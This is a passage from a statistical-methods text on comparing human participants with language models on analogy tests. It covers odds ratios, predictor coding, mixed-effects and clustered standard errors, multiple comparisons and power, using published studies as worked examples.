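The interval for b is −1.00 ± 1.96 × 0.276, or −1.54 to −0.46. Converting both ends into odds ratios gives 0.21 to 0.63. Dividing −1.00 by 0.276 gives a z-statistic of −3.62, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0003. The odds ratio interval and the p-value match the published results. The odds ratio interval is not symmetrical around 0.37 because it was calculated from an interval that is symmetrical on the log scale.

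The smallest counts, GPT-3's 51 right and 21 wrong answers, account for 88% of the variance behind this standard error. The calculation treats the students' 972 answers as independent, although only 54 people gave them.

### From odds ratios to percentage points

Webb and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-3's odds of solving a digit matrix were 1.88 times the students' (interval 1.21 to 2.91). For letter strings, the odds ratio was 1.76 (interval 1.34 to 2.31).

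An odds ratio of 1.88 means that GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times people's odds. The difference in percentage points depends on people's score. If people solve 50% of the problems, their odds are 1, the model's odds are 1.88, and the model's accuracy is 1.88/2.88, or 65%. The model is then 1.3 times as likely as a person to be right, not 1.88 times.

| People's accuracy | People's odds | Model's odds | Model's accuracy | Gap in points |
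|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 32% | 12 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.88 | 65% | 15 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 7.52 | 88% | 8 |
| 95% | 19.00 | 35.72 | 97% | 2 |

If people are 50% accurate, the ends of the interval, odds ratios of 1.21 and 2.91, correspond to model accuracies of 55% and 74%.

Readers can also mistake an odds ratio below 1 for a very poor score. On the stories, GPT-3's accuracy was 71% and the students' was 87%, so GPT-3 scored about four-fifths as high. The odds ratio was 0.37, which could be misread as GPT-3 doing about a third as well. Studies that report odds ratios should therefore also give the accuracies.

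### Interactions and the coding of predictors

An interaction is a difference in the size of one factor's effect at different levels of another factor. In the shuffled-alphabet study, if GPT-4 trails people slightly when the step is one letter (interval size 1) and badly when it is two (interval size 2), there is an interaction between the type of solver and the interval size. A regression represents it with an extra term:

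log-odds = a + b × model + c × size 2 + d × (model × size 2)

"Model" is 1 for the model and 0 for people, and "size 2" is 1 for an interval of 2 and 0 for an interval of 1. The equation then gives four results, one for each combination of group and interval.

| | People | Model | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval size 1 | a | a + b | b |
| Interval size 2 | a + c | a + b + c + d | b + d |

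With this coding, b is the gap between the model and people on interval-size-1 problems only, and the gap on the other problems is b + d. Statistical software reports b on the line for "model", and researchers often call it the main effect, although that term normally means an effect averaged over the other factors. Researchers can make b the average of the two gaps by coding interval size as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1.

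The coding of interval size can change the conclusion. Suppose the model trails people by 1.0 in log-odds at interval size 1 and leads by 1.0 at interval size 2. The main effect is −1.0 if size 1 is coded as 0 and size 2 as 1, +1.0 if those codes are swapped, and zero with −½/+½ coding. All three regressions fit the data equally well and predict the same accuracy in every condition, so a researcher can't detect the problem from the fit.

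In the methods section of the preprint, Webb and colleagues list a yes-or-no predictor for interval size, another for model versus people, and an interaction, without giving the numbers they used for coding. They report these p-values:

| Comparison in the preprint | P-value |
|---|---|
| People against GPT-4 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| People against GPT-4 with code execution | 0.496 |
| Interval size 1 against 2, people | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
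| Interval size 1 against 2, GPT-4 | below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Webb and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint on 14 April 2024 and a second on 29 April. In the second version, the score of GPT-4 with code execution rose from 28 to 30 out of 60 at interval size 2 and stayed at 40 at interval size 1. The main effect stayed at 0.496, whereas an average over both interval sizes would have risen from about 0.32 to about 0.51. The "main effect" therefore almost certainly compares people and the model at interval size 1 only.

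The researchers may have forgotten to update the number, but the other p-values support the same reading. If 0.496 refers to interval size 1, people must have solved 421 of their 594 problems at that size, since one more or one fewer would change the p-value to 0.48 or 0.51. The p-values for the other comparisons then determine most of the remaining scores. The counts below reproduce all the printed p-values.

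| | Interval size 1 | Interval size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 421 of 594 (71%) | 300 of 582 (52%) |
| GPT-4 | 138 of 300 (46%) | at most 41 of 300 (14%) |
| GPT-4 with code execution | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The 0/1 coding makes little difference for GPT-4 with code execution, because it trailed people by about 4 points at interval size 1 and 2 points at interval size 2. For GPT-4 without code execution, the p-value of 8.9 × 10⁻¹³ is for the gap at interval size 1, where people's odds of answering correctly were 2.9 times GPT-4's. At interval size 2, their odds were at least 6.7 times GPT-4's, so the coding understated the researchers' evidence that GPT-4 struggled.

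### Main effects in the 2023 paper

The same issue probably affects the odds ratio of 1.76 for letter strings, where it favours the model. Each problem had from zero to three generalizations, which are extra changes between the example and the string to be solved, such as running the second string backwards or using numbers instead of letters. Webb and colleagues conclude from the odds ratio that GPT-3 had "stronger overall performance", driven mainly by the problems with no generalizations.

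The methods section mentions no interaction, but the width of the confidence interval suggests that the regression included one. The students gave 1,368 answers and GPT-3 gave 1,200. A ratio averaged over all these answers would have an interval of about 1.5 to 2.1, but the published interval is 1.34 to 2.31. That is about the width to expect if the regression fitted a separate line for each group across the four levels and reported the gap at zero generalizations, because a fitted line is less certain at its ends than in the middle. Analysing the zero-generalization problems on their own also gives the published ratio of 1.76.

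In the paper's other results, each generalization multiplied the students' odds of a correct answer by 0.66 and GPT-3's by 0.51. So each one reduced GPT-3's advantage, multiplying the ratio of its odds to the students' by 0.51/0.66, or 0.77.

| Generalizations | GPT-3's odds relative to the students' |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.81 |

On this reading, the average over the four levels is about 1.2, and GPT-3 did clearly better than people on easy problems but slightly worse on the hardest. In their replication with Mixtral-8x7B, De Varda and colleagues found that the model did not outperform people on letter strings, though they did reproduce the direction and significance of the effects for matrices and stories. Mixtral is a different model, so this doesn't show that the result for GPT-3 was wrong.

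The digit matrices included problems with one, two or three rules, and logic problems. A regression that treats these four types as separate categories needs three coefficients to compare them, but Webb and colleagues report a single odds ratio of 0.5 for problem type. They must therefore have numbered the types in order, which assumes that each step changes the odds by the same factor, including the step from three rules to logic. Logic problems contain only one rule, so there is no obvious reason to place them one step after three-rule problems.

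The interval for the matrix odds ratio, 1.21 to 2.91, is also more than twice as wide as an average over all 2,560 answers would give. The ratio of 1.88 probably also measures the gap between GPT-3 and the students at the start of a fitted line. If the problem types were numbered from 1, the line starts at type 0, which doesn't exist, so the ratio doesn't describe any problem that anyone solved. GPT-3 still outscored the students on all four types in the paper's chart, so the direction of the result is not in doubt, but the size of the average advantage is less clear.

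Researchers can avoid these issues by reporting the gap in percentage points for each type of problem, along with an average whose weights they state.

### From 0.496 to 0.92

In the 2025 article, the p-value for people against GPT-4 with code execution rose from 0.496 to 0.92, and the p-value for people against GPT-4 alone fell from 8.9 × 10⁻¹³ to below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In the main text, Webb and colleagues describe the test only as a logistic regression.

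A change of coding alone can't explain the new values, because the answers themselves seem to have changed. The article gives GPT-4's accuracy as 21.7%, but in the preprint its 138 right answers at interval size 1 were already 23% of all 600 problems, before counting any at interval size 2. GPT-4 with code execution also appears to have new data. The share of its errors that followed a valid alternative rule was 40% in the first version of the preprint, 46% in the second and 38% in the article.

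A p-value of 0.92 means the gap was about a tenth of its standard error. With the standard errors estimated above, that is about half a point for 120 problems and a third of a point for 600. The p-value alone doesn't show how large the observed gap was or how large the true gap could be, so the article's readers would learn more from the gap and its confidence interval.

### Significant in one group but not in another

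The revision of the preprint also shows how a small change in scores can move a p-value across the 0.05 threshold. In the first version, Webb and colleagues reported that interval size 2 was harder than interval size 1 for people, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with code execution. GPT-4 with code execution scored 40 out of 60 on interval size 1 and 28 out of 60 on interval size 2 (p = 0.028). In the second version, the scores were 40 and 30 (p = 0.066).

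In the second version, the larger step lowered accuracy by 19 points for people and by 17 points for the model that could run code. The p-value was much smaller for people (P = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹) because they gave 1,176 answers and the model gave 120. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the p-values that the larger step made the problems harder only for people.

To find out whether the larger step affected people and the model differently, we have to test the difference between the two drops, which is the interaction. The drop in log-odds was 0.83 for people and 0.69 for the model. The difference is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.40 (p ≈ 0.73). In the first version of the preprint, the two drops were almost identical. Neither version provides evidence that the step size affected people and the model differently.

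The 2023 paper contains a similar comparison. GPT-3 did significantly better than guessing on the near analogies, where the stories had similar characters (P = 0.0039), but not on the far analogies, where the characters and settings differed (P = 0.065). Webb and colleagues note that only people showed a significant effect on the far analogies. They later describe GPT-3 as limited in judging causal relations, particularly between stories from different domains.

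These p-values correspond to 27 right answers out of 36 for the near analogies and 24 out of 36 for the far ones. A test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.44. The far analogies may well have been harder for GPT-3, as they often are for people, but a difference of three answers is not enough to show it. The evidence that GPT-3 did worse than the students on the stories as a whole is much stronger, because it comes from comparing the two directly.

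In the preprint, people did significantly better than GPT-4 but not significantly better than GPT-4 with code execution. That pattern alone does not show that running code helped, since a small enough sample would also make the second difference non-significant. The direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is better evidence. At interval size 1, the version with code execution solved 67% of the problems and the version without it solved 46% (p ≈ 0.004). At interval size 2 the difference was larger, with 50% solved with code execution and 14% or less without it.

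In the 2025 article, Webb and colleagues made such direct comparisons using a version of GPT-4 that wrote out its reasoning before answering but could not run code. It did better than ordinary GPT-4 (P = 0.004), worse than GPT-4 with code execution (P = 4.4 × 10⁻⁵) and worse than people (P = 3 × 10⁻⁸). When asked for the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. These tests, along with one of a version that had code execution but was told not to use it, support the claim that counting was the difficulty, whether or not the difference from people was significant.

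## Treating participants and problems as random samples

The logistic regression on the story analogies treated 972 answers from 54 students as if 972 students had given them, so its p-value is too small if the students differ in ability or the stories in difficulty. Researchers can correct this by adding participants and problems to the regression, or by adjusting the standard errors afterwards. Neither correction makes up for having tested only one language model.

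### What the missing terms change

The regressions in the analogy studies had predictors for the group and the kind of problem, but not for the individual participant or problem. This omission matters for the story analogies, where GPT-3's odds of choosing the right story were 0.37 times the students' odds, with a standard error of 0.276 on the log scale.

Each student judged 18 stories, so the students' answers come in groups of 18. GPT-3's 72 answers come in groups of four, because its comparisons used the same 18 source stories four times each, once for every combination of analogy type (near or far) and order of the two options. If GPT-3 misunderstood a story, it probably got several of that story's four comparisons wrong.

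| Assumption about the answers | Standard error | 95% interval for the odds ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent, as published | 0.276 | 0.21 to 0.63 | 0.0003 |
| Correlation of 0.2 within each student | 0.327 | 0.19 to 0.70 | 0.002 |
| Also a correlation of 0.3 within each of GPT-3's stories | 0.409 | 0.17 to 0.82 | 0.015 |

Both correlations are assumed values. The students still do better than GPT-3, but the p-value in the last row is about 50 times the published one. Webb and colleagues avoided the problem when they tested whether the students did better than guessing, by averaging each student's answers and testing the 54 averages. They used single answers for the comparison with GPT-3.

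### Clark's argument about problems

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized researchers for drawing conclusions about language from a few words. A typical experiment might find that people recognize 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The researchers would show statistically that new participants would probably do the same, then write about nouns and verbs in general. Clark pointed out that their test supported a claim about only those 40 words.

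A fixed effect is a factor whose levels are the only ones the conclusion covers, such as students versus GPT-3. A random effect is a factor whose levels are a sample from a larger population, such as the 54 students. Clark argued that the words in an experiment are usually a sample too, so researchers should treat them as a random effect. He called the failure to do so the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

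Treating only the people as a random sample can produce false findings very often. Suppose two kinds of puzzle are equally hard on average, but the success rates of individual puzzles vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Fifty people attempt six puzzles of each kind. A test that makes this mistake will find a significant difference between the two kinds in about 54% of such studies, instead of the intended 5%, because the six puzzles of one kind often happen to be easier than the six of the other. Recruiting more people raises this rate, because the test becomes more likely to detect the chance difference between the two sets of puzzles.

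Clark proposed combining two tests. Each produces an F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation expected by chance. F₁ treats participants as the sample and F₂ treats words or problems as the sample. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

In a study with about 40 participants and 20 problems, the threshold for significance is a little above 4, so an F₁ of 8 and an F₂ of 5 are both significant. But min F′ is 40/13, or about 3.1, which is not significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated these tests and found that using F₁ or F₂ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found that min F′ misses real effects too often when problems differ little in difficulty.

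Clark's argument applies to reasoning tests as well as to words. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* points out that researchers who study syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) usually want to draw conclusions about all syllogisms, not only the ones they tested.

### A regression with participants and problems in it

Min F′ requires a complete table of averages and isn't well suited to right-or-wrong answers. Mixed-effects models, which contain both fixed and random effects, have largely replaced it. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) shows how to fit them with ordinary software and uses simulations to illustrate their advantages over the older tests. A companion article, *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), covers answers scored right or wrong.

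For participant i and problem j, the logistic version is

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × model + c × condition + Pᵢ + Qⱼ

The first three terms work as in an ordinary logistic regression. The constant a is the log-odds for an average person on an average problem in the condition coded 0, b is the gap between the language model and people, and c is the effect of a condition such as interval size.

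Pᵢ is how much better or worse participant i is than the average person, and Qⱼ is how much easier or harder problem j is than the average problem. The regression assumes that Pᵢ and Qⱼ each follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and it estimates the two standard deviations instead of a separate coefficient for every participant and problem. The standard errors of b and c then allow for how the results would vary with new people and new problems.

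If P has a standard deviation of 1 and an average person solves a problem 75% of the time (a log-odds of 1.10), a person one standard deviation above average has a log-odds of 2.10 and solves it 89% of the time. A person one standard deviation below average has a log-odds of 0.10 and solves it 52% of the time.

The random effects for participants and problems are crossed, because one person answers many problems and many people may answer one problem. Pupils in schools are nested, since each pupil belongs to one school. Older software handled nested effects much more easily than crossed ones.

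Adding random effects usually changes the odds ratio as well as its standard error. A plain regression compares the average model answer with the average human answer. A mixed model compares the language model with an average person on the same problem, which gives an odds ratio further from 1. If P and Q both have a standard deviation of 1, a plain odds ratio of 1.76 corresponds to about 2.1 in a mixed model. Both are correct, but they measure slightly different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

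The study design limits which terms the regression can estimate. In the shuffled-alphabet study, six answers per participant are enough for a rough estimate of how much participants differ, but one human answer per problem is not enough to estimate how much problems differ. The regression for that study could include the six problem types as fixed effects and a random effect for participants only.

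### A language model is one participant

The regression has a P value for each person, and the language model is also an individual with its own level of ability. Its coefficient b therefore combines two quantities:

b = (average gap between language models and people) + (this model's difference from the average language model)

A study of one model can't separate the average difference between models and people from that model's own difference from the average model. It can only estimate their sum. Similarly, researchers who compared 57 Canadians with one Norwegian could show that the Norwegian did better than the average Canadian, but not that Norwegians generally do better than Canadians.

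GPT-3's lead on the simplest letter strings corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.1, or 0.74 on the log-odds scale. If students' abilities have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, 46% of students are at least 0.74 above or below the average student. The lead is therefore about what we would expect if GPT-3 were one more student.

*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes the same difficulty for tests that researchers move from brains to language models. A model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) is a single system, so there is no population of systems to sample. Researchers who use the problems as their sample instead make an assumption that the original human study did not need.

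### Why repeated runs are not extra participants

Researchers often run a model as many times as they have participants and analyse the runs as if they were people. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that runs with the same prompt may well be independent, but not in the way different people are, so counting them as participants makes the sample look larger and the confidence intervals narrower.

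Runs of the same model differ only by chance, while people also differ in ability. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 28 problems, its score will vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. After 10,000 runs, we would know its average score on these problems almost exactly, but we would have learned nothing about other models.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, published data that show the difference. They gave letter-string problems to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models. Everyone attempted five problems each in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented alphabet of symbols such as * @ %. Each model took the test 55 times, close to the number of adults, at temperature zero. To make the runs differ, the researchers shifted the letters,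 so that one version of a problem used a b and another used b c. They entered each run as a participant in an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain.

With five problems per alphabet and accuracy p, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/5). The table compares this with the observed spread on the symbol problems.

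| Group | Average | Standard deviation of scores | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Children | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Adults and children vary much more than luck would produce, because some of them are better at the task than others. The models' runs vary about as much as luck predicts. (GPT-4o's runs vary less, which can happen when some problems are much harder than others.)

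The 55 runs also repeat many problems. Each model gave about 275 answers to only about 20 to 25 distinct problems per alphabet, made from four shifted versions of each of five problems. Repeating a problem at temperature zero adds little information, although the earlier questions in each run could change the answer.

Stevenson and colleagues conclude that children and adults carry their skill over to unfamiliar alphabets and that these models don't. The gaps are too large to be a product of the analysis. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 0.74 on Greek to 0.27 on symbols, while the adults' averages stayed between 0.88 and 0.91. Clark's argument still limits the conclusion, because the researchers used only one list of symbols, and another might have been easier or harder for the models.

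### Five answers to each question

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, tested people and models on analogies between words and symbols. For example, if "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. Each of the 194 people they recruited, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, answered one quiz of four questions. They ran a logistic regression on individual answers, with condition and type of solver as predictors, but no term for participant or question.

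In the basic condition, the published coefficients match 64 right answers out of 72 for people, 63 out of 80 for GPT-4 and 65 out of 80 for Claude 3. That condition had 16 questions, so each model answered each question five times.

In one harder condition, GPT-4 did significantly better than people (P = 0.015). Solvers had to work out, for example, that a family member's gender determined the symbol and their generation determined how many symbols appeared. The coefficients match 28 right answers out of 40 for GPT-4 and 25 out of 56 for people. But GPT-4 answered each of eight questions five times, and the 56 human answers came from about 14 people. If the correlation is 0.5 between GPT-4's answers to the same question and 0.2 between answers from the same person, the p-value rises to 0.12. GPT-4 may still have been better, but the evidence is much weaker.

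Questions clearly differed in difficulty elsewhere in the study. Everyone who took one of the quizzes with unrelated words got all four questions right. Musker and colleagues think this could have happened by chance.

Another p-value in the paper is wrong because the code in its appendix miscalculates the test statistic. To test an interaction, researchers fit the regression with and without it and double the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how well each version fits the data. The code instead multiplies the difference by the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of coefficients added. In the test of whether the gap between Claude 3 and people varied across the second experiment's four conditions, this gave a statistic of 11.6 (P = 0.021). The correct value is 5.8 (P ≈ 0.12), so there is little evidence that the gap varied. The other interactions in the appendix remain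 significant after the same correction.

### Which conclusions one model can support

A study with one model can support a conclusion about that model, at a stated version and setting, on problems like those in the test. It can also compare the model with the population from which the study drew its participants. In all but one condition, the students at Brown scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a group Musker and colleagues recruited through Prolific. A random effect for participants does not account for this kind of difference between populations.

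A confidence interval for one model can't support a conclusion about language models in general. The seven models that Musker and colleagues tested in their basic condition scored about 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.81. If we treat these as a random sample of language models, the average is 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.82. This is far wider than the interval for any one model, and most of that width reflects differences between older, smaller models and newer, larger ones.

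Even that interval is hard to interpret, because the seven models are not a random sample. Two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and models from one developer probably share training data and methods. The population also changes every few months as developers release new systems. Most researchers want to know what the best current models can do, so the average of all models is of little interest to them. It is usually better to name the models tested and draw conclusions about them.

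### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can also keep the ordinary average or regression and correct only its standard error. A clustered standard error lets answers within a group, called a cluster, be related in any way, and assumes only that different clusters are independent. For an average score, the steps are:

1. Subtract the overall average from each answer.
2. Add up these differences within each cluster.
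3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of answers.

In the invented table of five people and four problems, the overall average is 0.60, or 2.4 right answers per person. The five people's totals differ from 2.4 by 1.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −1.4. The squares of these differences add up to 5.2, so the standard error clustered by person is √5.2/20, or 0.114. If we cluster by problem instead, the totals differ from their average of 3 by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the standard error is √10/20, or 0.158.

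Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages.

| Test | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
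| RACE-H | Reading passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

For DROP, clustering the questions by passage widens the 95% interval from about ±0.9 points to about ±2.6. The standard error grows by a factor of 3.05, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. Miller lists 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, and the correction is small.

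Clustered standard errors depend on fewer assumptions than a mixed model, because they don't require abilities to follow a normal distribution or the answers in every cluster to be equally alike. However, they need many clusters, because each cluster contributes only one total. A common rule of thumb is at least 40. With the five invented people, the clustered value of 0.114 is about 11% smaller than the 0.127 from the five personal scores. Software can correct for this shortfall, but an estimate from only five people would still be poor. The method would suit the 57 students who solved letter strings, but not the 18 stories.

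Clustering by participant also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. To include both, researchers can cluster once by participant and once by problem, add the two variances, and subtract the unclustered variance so that the random variation in single answers is not counted twice. For the invented table, this gives a standard error of √(0.0130 + 0.0250 − 0.0120), or 0.161.

A mixed model handles crossed groups, missing answers and small clusters more naturally, and also estimates how much people and problems vary. The speaker in a 2025 talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, called Miller's formulas "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because decades-old regression models cover nearly all such cases.

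Mixed models also estimate the standard deviation of problem difficulty imprecisely when there are few problems. With five problems, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with 18 it runs from 0.75 to 1.5 times. Sometimes the software estimates that the standard deviation is exactly zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. The mixed model then gives the same standard errors as a regression without the random effect for problems.

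In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated data with built-in clusters. He first fitted a mixed model, which detected no clustering. Miller's formula, applied to 250 simulated clusters, gave standard errors about 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones. Mandujano Reyes recommends comparing the two methods, since a large disagreement suggests that the data are more alike within some clusters than within others.

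### How many random effects to include

The regression above assumes that a hard problem is equally hard for people and for the language model, which is often false. Stevenson and colleagues give the average accuracy on each of their five problems, combining the three alphabets.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
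| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

If we treat the five problems as a random sample, the average gap of 24 points has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 43 points. More adults or more runs would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which five problems the researchers chose.

A random effect that shifts every answer to a problem by the same amount, like Qⱼ, is a random intercept. To let the gap between people and the model vary from problem to problem, researchers add a random slope, a term Sⱼ × model with its own standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1 on the log-odds scale and there are 18 problems, variation between problems alone gives the gap a standard error of 1/√18, or about 0.24. A regression with only random intercepts leaves out this source of error.

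Researchers disagree about how many slopes to include. In 2013 Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily argued that a study testing a hypothesis fixed in advance should include every random intercept and slope that its design allows. In their simulations, regressions with only random intercepts gave too many false positives. Critics, including Baayen and Bates from the 2008 paper, replied that the data are often too limited to estimate the full model, so the software fails to find a solution or returns a singular fit. They added that the full model makes real effects harder to detect when the slopes barely vary, and recommended keeping only the terms that the data support.

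Current studies take both approaches. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, which tests how speakers of English and Mandarin think about objects and events, reports the full model wherever the software could fit it and a reduced one otherwise. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* had only 24 words for each direction of translation. The full model gave singular fits and unstable estimates, so the researchers used random intercepts alone. *Electrophysiology Reveals the Neural Dynamics of Naturalistic Auditory Language Processing* uses a single random intercept for participants, arguing that the advice to include everything was meant for confirmatory studies and that its own study was exploratory.

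When comparing people with a model, the most important random slope is group by problem, because b is the result people usually quote. Including it requires several human answers to each problem. A slope for group by participant is impossible because each participant belongs to only one group. With only five problems, reporting the gap for each one is probably better than relying on a standard deviation estimated from five values.

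### NIST's model of benchmark scores

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended mixed models for testing AI systems. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard has a variety of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has general-knowledge questions in many languages.

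The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The two estimates are about the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

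According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual standard error gives intervals that are far too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, though averaging several answers per question gives narrower intervals. The mixed model, which treats question difficulty as a random effect, gives the narrowest intervals. This extra precision depends on the model's assumptions about the questions, some of which the same analysis can check.

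The mixed model also splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", they answered questions about small tables of data, and in "Formal Fallacies", they judged whether arguments were logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, and scores differed more between questions. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A model can average 83% by almost always solving the same five-sixths of the questions, or by having an 83% chance of solving each one.

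Separating these two sources of variation requires several answers to the same question from the same person or model. This is easy with a model, but people remember their earlier answers. In most human data, a person's inconsistency therefore can't be separated from their particular strengths and weaknesses.

The estimated difficulties of GPQA-Diamond questions only weakly matched the labels that question writers had given them. Questions labelled "expert" were not clearly harder for the 22 models than those labelled "hard undergraduate". This could mean that people and models find different questions hard, or that the labels are inaccurate for people too. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology ones.

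### Several models on one test

Studies that compare people with several models run many tests, which raises the chance that at least one will be significant by luck. Stevenson and colleagues tested two human groups and four models, which make 15 possible pairs. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulated studies. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

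Mandujano Reyes also analysed six small, freely available models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. He treated the subjects and questions as random effects but the models as fixed effects, so his conclusions are about those six models.

His first regression included a random effect for subject but not for question, so it did not account for every model having answered the same questions. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from comparing the models question by question. Leaving out a random effect can therefore make a standard error too large as well as too small.

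Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before he corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, three differed significantly in the question-by-question comparison, but only two of those three did in the mixed model. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

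## How many participants and problems are needed

The standard error depends mostly on the number of people and problems, so researchers can estimate it before collecting data and work out the smallest difference their study could detect. Webb and colleagues did not do this for either the 2023 paper or the shuffled-alphabet study.

### Two kinds of error

A comparison between people and a model can produce a type I error, or false positive, which is a significant difference where none exists. The 0.05 threshold keeps the chance of this at 5%, provided the standard error is right. It can also produce a type II error, or false negative, which is a failure to find a difference that does exist. The chance of a false negative depends on the size of the true difference and the size of the study, and the threshold does not limit it. Power is the chance of finding a difference of a given size if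 it exists.

In the test of GPT-4 with code execution on the shuffled alphabet, 196 people answered six problems each and the model answered 120. If the model's true accuracy were 10 points below people's, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.0 points, and an observed gap would be statistically significant only if it exceeded 9.8 points. Across many repeats of the study, the observed gaps would vary around 10 points with a standard deviation of 5.0, so only 51% of them would be significant.

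Low power also exaggerates the differences a study finds significant. If the true gap were 5 points, the same study would find it significant only 17% of the time, and each significant result would show a gap of at least 9.8 points, about twice the true one.

### The minimum detectable difference

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. For a significant result, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies will observe a larger one, which gives 50% power. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true gap therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in total:

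minimum detectable difference = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

For 90% power, the multiplier is 3.24. The table gives the formula's results for the shuffled-alphabet study. As before, we assume that people and the model are both about 60% accurate and that the intraclass correlation between one person's answers is 0.3.

| | Model answers 120 problems | Model answers 600 problems | Unlimited problems |
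|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Minimum detectable difference | 14.0 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Power if the true gap is 2 points | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| Power if the true gap is 5 points | 17% | 38% | 60% |
| Power if the true gap is 10 points | 51% | 91% | 99% |

These figures do not depend heavily on the assumed correlation. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minimum detectable difference is 13.4 points with 120 problems and 7.4 points with 600.

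If the true gap was 4 points, about the size that the preprint's scores suggest at interval size 1, the study had about a 13% chance of detecting it. If Webb and colleagues had given the model 600 problems, as they did for GPT-4 without code execution, the smallest gap the study could detect would have been little more than half as large, without paying participants more.

### The human floor

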